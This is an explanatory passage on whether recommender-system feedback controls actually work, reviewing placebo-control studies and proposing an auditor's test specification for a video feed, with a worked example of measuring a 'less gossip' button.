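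Participants who expected updates rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 out of 7 on average, slightly above the midpoint, although the system used none of their feedback. This belief did not significantly change their trust or their estimates of accuracy. Those who redrew the markings were more likely to think that the system had got worse, perhaps because correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. Trust ratings did not differ significantly in this experiment, although according to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust in this setting. The laboratory's earlier study had found such an effect.

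The other two experiments used a more subjective task. People reviewed software that sorted passages into history and computer science, and some of them corrected its list of the most relevant words. Participants thought the software became more accurate over the rounds, although it did not. Those who gave no feedback thought so too, so a feeling of control cannot explain the perceived improvement.

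Honeycutt and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an earlier study of a system that recommends academic papers. Users who could adjust its weights judged the same recommendations more relevant, and tended to accept recommendations right after an adjustment. A control can thus increase satisfaction without improving the recommendations, which gives a company a reason to add controls whether or not they work.

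People can reasonably value a control they haven't used. A train passenger can be glad of an emergency brake she has never pulled, and Kumar and colleagues' participants really could have edited their plans. To find out whether a control works, a researcher has to compare what happens when people use it with what happens when they use a control that does nothing, as Mozilla did.

### A specification for one video feed

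The table uses the example of a viewer who wants to learn to cook and to see less celebrity gossip. It lists what a feed could let her do and how an independent auditor could test each feature.

| Function | What the viewer can do | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Write what she wants this month, answer two short questions, and set a time after which no video starts unless she presses play | Share of recommended videos that independent raters say fit her request, compared with similar viewers whose request the ranking ignores |
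| Teach | Mark a video "don't learn from this", or set a narrow rule such as "no gossip on weekdays" | Change in later recommendations, and the number of wanted videos that the rule removes by mistake |
| Monitor | Guess how much of last week's feed was gossip, then see the true figure beside her request | Share of viewers who notice when the auditor secretly adds gossip, and the share who report a change when there was none |
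| Intervene | Reject a video, a channel or a whole topic, and choose for how long | Unwanted recommendations after a working button, compared with a button that does nothing |
| Learn | See and delete the interests that the system has inferred, and say that she wants to leave a topic | Number of actions and days before the topic falls to the level she asked for |

The auditor would need viewers' consent for the hidden changes and inactive buttons, and should restore the normal feed afterwards. Viewers should also use a survey outside the feed to say what they want.

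Suppose 2,000 viewers press a button to ask for less gossip, but the auditor has arranged for it to have no effect for a random half of them. Over the next 200 recommendations, viewers with the inactive button see an average of 20 gossip videos and the others see six, so the working button produces a 70% reduction. If both groups rate their control over the feed at about 5.5 out of 7, the company's satisfaction surveys cannot be used to determine whether the button works.

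The auditor should then count everyone who wants less gossip, including those who never press the button. If only one in ten of these people uses it, and they all saw equal amounts of gossip at first, the total they see falls by just 7%. Moving the button to where people will see it, or asking them a question once a month, might do more good than making it work perfectly for the few who find it. The auditor should also record how long people spend on all these controls, because a viewer who opened the app to learn to make soup may not want to spend ten minutes a week supervising it.
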